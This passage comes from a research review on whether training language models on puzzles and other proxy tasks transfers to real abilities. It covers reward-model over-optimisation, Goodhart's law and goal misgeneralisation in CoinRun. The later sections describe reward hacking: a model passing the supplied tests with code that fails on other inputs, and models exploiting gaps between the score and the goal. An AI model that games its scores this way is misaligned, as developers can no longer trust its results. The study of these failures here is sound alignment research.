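Training on one puzzle never raised the score on another by more than half a point, and jigsaw training lowered the rotation score by 19 points. But the jigsaw-trained model's average over nine ordinary image benchmarks rose from 64.9 to 67.8.

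That improvement may be less general than it looks. The nine-test scores come from a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On six of the tests, such a prompt lowered the untrained model's average from 74.9 to 72.9 but raised the jigsaw-trained model's average from 75.2 to 75.7. Jigsaw training therefore added 2.8 points with the prompt and 0.3 without it. Much of what the model learned may have been how to write out its reasoning without losing accuracy.

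### Puzzles, maths and code

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B each on knights-and-knaves puzzles, logic-grid puzzles, or both, which gave six models. The average maths score rose in five of the six, but the average coding score rose in only two.

Knights-and-knaves training, for example, raised the base model's maths average from 22.5 to 35.9 but lowered its coding average from 67.5 to 56.1. When the researchers added logic grids to the training, the coding average rose to 71.4 instead. Maths performance fell only once, after the instruction-trained model was trained on logic grids alone. Its score on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a total, fell from 24.4 to 2.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the grids' fixed format.

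The effects of training on separate domains were not additive either. Training the base model on maths alone lowered its coding score by 3.2 points, and training it on puzzles alone raised the score by 3.9. These effects sum to a gain of 0.7 points, but training on both domains lowered the score by 22.6.

Some of these losses may be due more to format than to ability. The researchers tested the instruction-trained model that had been further trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, using two different templates around each question. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 73.2% with the template from training and 1.8% with Qwen's standard one. Changing the template is unlikely to have removed nearly all of the model's mathematical ability.

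### Harder problems, recombined skills and new strategies

Labels such as "maths" and "logic" don't specify how far a target is from the training tasks. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, control this more closely with 40 generators of maths problems. They distinguish three ways in which a test can go beyond training:

- Harder instances need the same method on a larger problem. A model that has practised counting rectangles inside an octagon has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
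- Recombined skills need two methods that the model has practised separately. It may have found common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and now has to find the common factor of two polynomials.
- New strategies are necessary when the practised method becomes hopeless. In training, the model counts the words it can spell from a few letters by going through the cases. In the test, it has to count words of length *n* when it has *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter *n* times.

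The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on 1,000 problems per setting. Accuracy improved most on harder instances. On zebra puzzles, where the solver matches people to attributes using a list of clues, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the training difficulty and reached 83% on harder puzzles. The gains did not extend to the hardest common-factor problems, where accuracy stayed at 3% whether training covered the two or the four easiest levels.

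Training also improved the separate skills, but scores on problems that combined them typically rose by less than 6 points. When the two skills were closely related, scores rose by 7.5 to 15 points. On problems that needed a new strategy, the trained model often scored 0%. The only notable gain there was 10 points, and the model's written solutions showed that it was still using the old method, on variants simple enough for that method to work.

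The most informative result comes from problems about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows. Training raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points, but accuracy on problems that needed a different approach fell from 70% to 40%. The model could already solve most of those, so training seems to have displaced a method that worked. This is better evidence for the default-strategy explanation than the drops in Gym-V, which started from very low scores.

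OMEGA also helps reconcile the local view with the gains Kabra and colleagues found on longer chains of facts. A longer chain repeats a kind of step the model has practised, so it is closer to a harder instance of the same task than to a new combination of skills. However, Sun and colleagues deliberately trained on a narrow set of problems, so their results may understate what a model would learn from a broader set.

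### Whether mixed training answers the objection

Defenders of synthetic tasks can point out that mixing domains removed much of the damage in several of these studies. In the order-sensitivity study, training on maths, science and logic together gave 95.4% on logic and 40.0% on science, compared with 63.8% and 27.0% in the worst sequence. Li and colleagues got their best overall average by combining maths, code and puzzles, which avoided the collapse in coding. In the six-domain study, an even mixture beat every single-domain run on every target.

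The PuzzleCraft mixture contained only 10,000 rotation puzzles, whereas the rotation-only model trained on about 83,000. The model trained on the mixture still scored 12 points higher on rotation, so the other puzzles probably helped, even though neither helped on its own.

Transfer may also be easier to predict during training than beforehand. Yang, Liu and colleagues compare how training on each domain would change the model's parameters. If two domains push the parameters in similar directions, a small step on one should also help the other. Choosing domains partly by this measure raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only how much the model was learning from each domain. But the measure works only for domains already in the training mixture, so developers can't use it to predict how training will affect a target outside the mixture.

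The same limitation weakens the whole reply. Most of these mixtures included the tested domains, so a good score may show only that the model practised each domain without getting worse at the others. On PuzzleCraft's nine ordinary benchmarks, which were not part of the training, the mixture averaged 67.0 and jigsaw training alone averaged 67.8. Mixing can also lower scores. In Li and colleagues' study, the base model's puzzle average was 62.0 after puzzle training and 49.7 after training on all three domains. These mixtures were small, and a collection of hundreds of environments might behave differently.

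The evidence for the local view is also limited in scale. Each domain in these matrices consists of only one or a few datasets, so the logic column in the four-domain study shows how well other training prepares a model for knights-and-knaves puzzles, not for logic in general. The language models had at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model may have more strategies and choose among them better, in which case narrow training would do less harm. The far larger Corecraft model improved on outside benchmarks, but its training tasks were also much richer than these puzzles, so its size may not be the reason.

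Measuring the same transfer matrix on models of very different sizes would separate these explanations. Jeddi and colleagues did part of this by training newer Qwen models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on jigsaw puzzles. The models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks rose by 2.6, 2.9 and 1.9 points, respectively. That range of sizes is too narrow to reveal a trend, and they report transfer between the puzzles for only one model.

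## The view that the starting model decides what transfers

Training on the same mathematical puzzles from Reasoning Gym improved a Qwen model's score on competition problems far more than a Llama model's. This difference is hard to explain if the models learned either a general skill, which should have helped both, or habits that suit only puzzles, which should have helped neither.

Some researchers argue that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, and that proxy training mainly brings those abilities out or makes them more reliable. On this view, training on puzzles transfers when the model can already do the target task some of the time. Qwen may have had more mathematical ability for proxy training to bring out than Llama did.

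### What repeated attempts reveal

The main evidence comes from pass@*k* at large *k*. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@128 of 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or about 99.9%, so a large rise in pass@1 need not mean a new ability.

Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions across a whole benchmark. Suppose a model solves each of 60 problems on 5% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 is 3% and its pass@128 is about 60%. If, after training, it solves each of 50 problems on 80% of attempts and never solves the rest, its pass@1 rises to 40% but its pass@128 falls to 50%.

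However, failing 128 times does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand has an 88% chance of failing all 128. More attempts also give the model more chances to guess the right answer.

### Untrained models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before RLVR than after it.

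The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection, and on MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 1 attempt and with 256.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 | Training problems, 256 | Held-out problems, 1 | Held-out problems, 256 | MATH500, 1 | MATH500, 256 |
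|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the transfer came early. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones and 1.9 on MATH500. This is consistent with training first making existing abilities more reliable and then fitting the model to particular problems. Some of the early gain may also come from better formatting, because the original model had no worked examples in its prompt and often formatted its answers badly.

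The evidence that RLVR added no new abilities here is stronger than the evidence that it removed old ones. The drop on MATH500 was four problems. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three produced models that matched or slightly exceeded the starting model on the held-out problems with 256 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses do not explain the original models' results. Yue and colleagues read these models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. Training also added few problems to those the original model could solve. In a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that the original model could solve.

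*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests how accuracy could rise without new methods. After RLVR, a Qwen model used its most successful reasoning patterns more often, while on some tasks the success rate within each pattern stayed about the same. Suppose one method works 80% of the time and another 20%. A model that uses the better method on 30% of problems and the other on the rest will score 38%. If it uses the better method on 90% of problems instead, it will score 74% without getting better at either method.

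Unlike RLVR, SFT on a stronger model's solutions improved results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found this by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The starting model may therefore limit RLVR more than imitation, because RLVR can only reward solutions that the model writes, while a teacher can supply solutions the model would almost never have written.

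### Rewards unrelated to the answer

If training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, it may work even when the rewards depend little on which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested an extreme case by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were for correct answers.

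Shao and colleagues trace the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Without clipping, the updates that strengthen and weaken any habit should cancel out, because chance decides which attempts score above average.

Clipping limits how much an update can change the probability of a word, for example by at most 20% of its old value in either direction. A word with a 5% probability can rise to 6% or fall to 4%. A word with a 90% probability can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping restrains only its falls. Over many random updates, the words and habits that are already common in the model's output tend to become more common, which improves its score only if those habits help.

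Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, confirm that clipping with random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable. But they find that greater predictability alone is not enough to improve accuracy, so this account is probably incomplete.

Much of the gain may not require training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an uninformative prompt raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

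The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards did not work for Llama3 or OLMo2, according to Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards*. The task matters too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two types of reasoning task but not on the others. The same paper cites a finding that the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, unlike Qwen2.5-Math, improved mainly by switching from reasoning in code to reasoning in words, which suggests that training can bring out different habits even in closely related models.

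Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to contamination, the presence of test questions in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers. However, its tests treat a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model had learned to reason through the question more reliably.

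Chen et al. believe their training data were uncontaminated because the datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This is weak evidence, because such lists can be incomplete and the model could have memorised test questions even if the training questions were clean. If memorisation explains the gains, they still depend on the starting model, but they are little evidence of better reasoning.

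These results weaken much of the evidence for transfer from puzzles, because most of the studies trained Qwen models and many measured transfer to mathematics. A useful control would be to train the same model on the same puzzles with random rewards. Any gain that also appears with random rewards is unlikely to have come from learning to solve the puzzles.

### Models with known pre-training data

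Standard mathematics and coding benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model has gained new abilities, because pre-training already covers those subjects heavily. Researchers also rarely know what data a commercial model was pre-trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided both problems by generating all the training data themselves. They trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems.

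Each problem began as a graph of quantities that depend on one another. For example, the number of lions in one zoo might equal the number of elephants in another plus a given amount. The number of operations determined the problem's depth, and the story determined its context, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The researchers could change either while holding the other fixed. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

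To study depth, they pre-trained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then used RL on problems from one of several ranges. On new problems within the pre-training range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on new problems in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved.

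Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities only when pre-training has left room for improvement on the target and the RL problems are hard for the model but still within its reach.

One objection is that longer problems only require the model to do familiar steps more reliably. That could explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it. A model that solves 85% of ten-step problems and makes errors at a constant rate per step should solve about 75% of eighteen-step problems. The original models were accurate on short problems but almost always failed on long ones, so they seem to have had trouble with length itself, and RL helped them overcome it.

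To study context, the researchers pre-trained the models on problems of every depth in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in a second. They varied how common the second setting was, then ran RL on both settings equally, at every depth.

When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, RL did not transfer the deeper reasoning to it. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. Their correct solutions to the harder problems often had structures unlike those in the first setting, so the models were not just reusing the same solutions with different nouns.

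This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, because the RL was the same each time and only the pre-training differed. It also shows that a little experience with the basic pieces was enough, and that the model did not need to have seen the finished skill. However, one per cent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million, and it is unclear how that threshold would change for a larger model that learns from ordinary text.

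The study also tested mid-training, a phase between pre-training and RL that still trains the model to predict text, but on data closer to the RL tasks. For the same total compute, a combination of mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the deepest problems. Mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while more RL helped on those with 15 to 20. A developer whose model gains little from a proxy may therefore do better to prepare the model before RL than to replace the proxy.

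### Problems beyond the untrained model

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for new abilities in a larger model with ordinary pre-training. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for building the factories, so the model could not have seen it before. In one family of tasks, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours.

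Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these tasks within 128 attempts. RLVR with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce. Giving partial credit for each test case a factory handled correctly helped at first, but progress soon stopped and almost no factory passed every test.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model with a reward that gave partial credit, then switched to a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Its success rate then jumped, and by the end of training it could solve the whole family of tasks. The researchers call this grokking, meaning sudden learning after a long period with little visible progress.

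The result is hard to explain as an ordinary gain in reliability, because zero successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems suggest a success rate below about one in 4,000. The model might still have had the ability in a very rare form, and during pre-training it had surely seen programs that search for patterns. It may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language, which would still be a useful new ability but less than inventing the method.

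Partial credit did not always work, and one harder family stayed at zero throughout. In another experiment, the same starting model trained on basic tasks and then on one of two families of similar difficulty. Practice at matching other colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, whereas practice at reading the colours as binary numbers did not. The starting model therefore cannot be the only thing that controls transfer.

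Sun and colleagues measured broader transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six basic kinds of simulation, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two kinds, up from almost none. Combined skills improved much less in OMEGA, the earlier study of generated maths problems. The researchers suggest that a model can combine two simulations by merging pieces of code, while combining maths skills may require a new strategy. The model still solved almost no problems in which the balls moved in qualitatively new ways, such as in perfectly repeating paths.

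### Puzzle training and olympiad mathematics

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* tracks transfer from puzzles to mathematics across two training stages. The researchers started with a version of OLMo3-7B that could solve almost none of their puzzles. They trained it first with SFT on correct puzzle solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, and then with RL on puzzles. Neither stage included mathematics problems, but the original model had already learned plenty of mathematics. The table shows results on 100 very hard olympiad-style problems and the average number of times each kind of step appeared in a written solution.

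| Measure | Before | After SFT | After ordinary RL | After RL with a novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with 1 attempt | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Solved within 32 attempts | 16% | 23% | 29% | 36% |
| Tentative ideas | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracking | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Here the improvement appears mainly when the model gets many attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. SFT on puzzles led the model to write longer solutions to maths problems, with more planning, checking and changes of direction. Checking rose from 0.1 to 4.0 steps per solution. Planning made up 17% of the model's steps in maths and 5.5% in puzzles, so it was not just repeating the patterns it used on puzzles.

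Ordinary RL made the model more persistent. The longest uninterrupted run of calculation, setup and checking roughly doubled, but tentative ideas fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The first approach usually worked on the training puzzles, so considering alternatives earned little reward. The novelty reward gave extra credit to correct solutions that the SFT model was unlikely to write.

The evidence that RL added new abilities is weaker than it looks in the table. After SFT, 86 of the model's 3,200 attempts succeeded, and after ordinary RL, 91 did. A problem counts as solved if any of its 32 attempts succeeds, so the six extra problems solved, which came with only five more successful attempts, could be due to chance. The rise from 16% to 36% over the whole process is harder to attribute to chance.

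The link between backtracking and success is also tentative. The model trained with the novelty reward solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model did not. Only 3 of its 24 successful attempts at those problems contained the patterns the researchers had singled out, in which the model tries ideas and abandons them. These patterns were still about eight times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones.

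On an easier competition, AIME 2025, SFT raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 34% to 73%, and the two kinds of RL added only two to four points. Most of the transfer there came from training on a teacher's reasoning about puzzles. This doesn't show whether that training gave the model new methods or led it to use ones it already had.

### Separating eliciting from teaching

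To tell whether proxy training elicits a method or teaches it, researchers need to know what the model had learned beforehand. OLMo3 is fully open, so they can search its training data for the methods that appear after training on puzzles. Finding a method there would not prove that the model had learned it, and a search could miss a method that is worded differently in the data.

A better test would be to pre-train two models on the same data, except with one skill removed from the second model's data, and then give both the same proxy training. If only the model pre-trained on the skill improves on the target, the proxy training probably brought out an existing ability. If both improve by similar amounts, proxy training can teach what pre-training left out. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with contexts comes close, but their models were tiny and could do only arithmetic.

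Repeating the test with models of several billion parameters would be expensive, and removing every trace of a common skill, such as backtracking, from ordinary text would be hard. An invented skill, like building factories in a new language, would be easier to control. Researchers could add its basic pieces to one copy of an open model during mid-training, give the other copy the same amount of unrelated text, and then train both on the same proxy. They could use the same design to study alignment training, where a model facing an unfamiliar ethical dilemma may revert to habits from pre-training.

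## The view that optimising a proxy pulls it away from the target

If a proxy score rewards something slightly different from what the developers want, further training may raise the score while lowering performance on the target. For example, a model asked to speed up a program may write code that passes every test the developers supplied but fails on an input they never tried. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who give this example, argue that more capable models can exploit smaller gaps between the score and the goal, so the problem could grow as models improve.

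Optimising a proxy pulls a model away from the target in two ways, which need different remedies. Sometimes the scoring rule contains errors, and the model learns to exploit them even though the tasks stay the same. In other cases the scoring rule is correct, but two different goals earn the same reward on the training tasks and the model learns the wrong one. Developers may not notice until the tasks change.

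Scoring errors matter less when a program can check answers exactly. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound program checks the proof, the proxy and the goal are the same. Most of the puzzles in the earlier experiments come close to this, but scores that a model has learned from human judgements do not. Much of the research on scoring errors concerns these learned scores.

### Goodhart's law

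In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four variants of his law, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise:

- Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some tall players who aren't very good.
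- Extremal Goodhart occurs when the correlation breaks down at extreme values. Longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, but a model that learns to maximise length will go far outside that range.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy does not change the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone, or a model, manipulates the proxy on purpose.

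The examples about length come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. These models score a language model's responses. Developers train them on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, then use their scores in place of the person's judgement.

Regressional Goodhart wastes effort but does not by itself make responses worse. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy score multiplied by Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)). If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score 4 points above average has an expected quality 2 points above average. The multiplier can't be negative, so a higher proxy score means a better response on average.

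That reassurance depends on very large errors being rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often extremely large errors occur. If a reward model occasionally overrates a response by a huge amount, the highest-scoring responses will mostly be ones it overrated.

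### How far developers can push a reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

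They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In RL, the proxy score is the reward. They measured how far each method moved the responses away from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score *R* followed these curves:

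$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and β controls how strongly it bends downwards later. The values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. With 60,000 responses, the gain falls to 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

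Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were barely better than chance at picking the response the gold model preferred. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

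Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike any the proxy learned from. If so, developers could collect new comparisons as the responses change and retrain the proxy on them. The RL formula implies that covering the same distance *d* in *k* stages, with a new proxy at each stage, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. This assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

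*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper's gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model. But a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence that the gold score rises and then falls.

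### How much preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data changes these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If developers have *M* comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

In this argument, the quality of each response is a random draw from a normal distribution. When *n* is large, the best of *n* draws is typically about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average. Picking the best of *n* responses uses a divergence of roughly log *n*, which explains the limit set by *K*. The limit set by *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and give no information about any others, so no method of using the data can do better than finding the best of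 those 2*M*. Once *K* is about as large as log *M*, moving the language model further from its starting point gains nothing and risks over-optimising the proxy.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, one in log *M* explained 99.0%, and one in √*M* explained 80.3%. The first two curves fit the smallest proxy almost equally well, but √log *M* fit significantly better than log *M* for the larger proxies.

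If the rule holds, collecting more preference data is an inefficient way to make a proxy safer to optimise. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the largest achievable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the larger number of comparisons. They also selected or reweighted responses that an existing model had written, rather than training a model against the proxies. Other researchers have tried to make the proxy harder to exploit, for example by combining several reward models, which Aouad and colleagues say can reduce over-optimisation.

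Gao and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the gold-model method. The method measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but human labels can also differ from what people want, for example when a person prefers an answer that only looks correct.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct score

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on thousands of levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

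Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one that earned reward. Running to the right is a proxy goal because it earned as much reward as collecting the coin throughout training. The agent picks up a proxy goal by itself, whereas developers choose a proxy objective. The researchers expect agents to learn proxy goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent reward.

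Another of their experiments shows that training can leave the intended goal ambiguous. Agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, with nothing to indicate whether colour or shape mattered. When they then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem 89% of the time.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training levels only needed enough coin positions to make running to the end a poor substitute for collecting the coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) claims success with a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning on the test levels without reward.

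Agents that can't see the coin sometimes run into it by accident. The original agents, trained only with the coin at the end, collected it more often than that, so "run right" describes most of the original agents' behaviour but probably not all of it.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define more exactly when this can happen. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. It is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy goal loses more than a fixed amount *C* on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a proportion α of the training levels are distinguishing, as are a larger proportion β of the levels in deployment. (This α and β have nothing to do with those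 in the reward-model curves.)

Suppose an agent following the proxy goal loses 1 point on each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere. If 2% of training levels are distinguishing, its average loss in training is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the same behaviour produces an average loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, solely because the mixture of levels has changed.

A developer could easily overlook a loss of 0.02, because training rarely finds a perfect agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than the loss developers tolerate, an agent that pursues only the proxy goal can count as nearly optimal. Training could therefore produce such an agent, but the theorem doesn't show that it will, and in CoinRun 2% was enough to teach most agents the right goal.

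The proposed remedy is to change which levels the agent practises. An agent's regret on a level is how far its score falls below the best possible score. Minimax-regret training tries to minimise regret on the mixture of levels where the agent's regret is highest. In the example, an algorithm that searches for high regret would select only distinguishing levels, raising the average training loss from 0.02 to 1. The agent could then improve only by pursuing the true goal. If its regret on the worst mixture falls to 0.02, its average loss in deployment can't exceed 0.02, whatever mixture of levels it meets.

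Selecting levels with low scores would not work as well because the algorithm might keep choosing impossible levels, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Regret on an impossible level is zero, since no agent could do better.

The researchers tested the idea in three maze games with a mouse. In one, the mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents in the corner and chest games needed about 10% of the levels to distinguish the right goal from the proxy before they learned it. In the dish game, they needed about 1%.

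They compared this with two regret-based methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, while the other also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, both methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The editing method did best when it could use the exact best score for each level. With that score, it performed well in all three games at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

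That result relied on a program that solves each maze, and no such program exists for most tasks. The researchers also estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved on a level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. Agents rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimates for those levels were too low and the regret looked small.

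The methods also can't replay levels that never occur. If the original mixture has no distinguishing levels, the editing method could succeed only if its edits created some. The approach addresses the wrong-goal problem but assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, which developers may have thought about least.

### Tasks that nobody can grade

Even people can't reliably score some tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. Developers might instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, since predictions are easy to score when the results are known. The two tasks seem related because both require understanding what drives a model's behaviour.

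Existing evaluations may not measure honesty well, a problem that also affects training directly on an alignment evaluation. If they don't, a model could predict the results perfectly and still design poor experiments. Without a trustworthy score for the experiments, developers could not tell whether the proxy had worked.

A more optimistic view is that RL on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually improve performance on uncheckable ones. Its supporters can point to writing, which models do well even though no program can grade it exactly. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it with human feedback. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people systematically misjudge. On those tasks, training for human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

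They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about generalisation to predict when a proxy will transfer, or find better ways to evaluate the target, for example by breaking it into parts that people can check. To study the first option, they suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends, so that researchers have the right answers but the training data doesn't contain them. Such experiments would be informative, but applying their results to ungradable tasks would still require assuming that the results hold there. The paper reports no experiments.

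### Holding out whole proxies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a broader test that could reveal some of these failures. Developers write many specific requirements instead of one proxy, and give each requirement its own tasks, scoring rule and maximum acceptable loss. They train on some requirements and keep others for testing.

A self-driving car might have one requirement to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. Testing it on new roads would show whether it had learned to imitate. Testing it on a requirement it never trained on could reveal something imitation left out, such as coming to a full stop at stop signs, which many human drivers don't do. Each requirement has its own limit, so excellent imitation can't make up for collisions.

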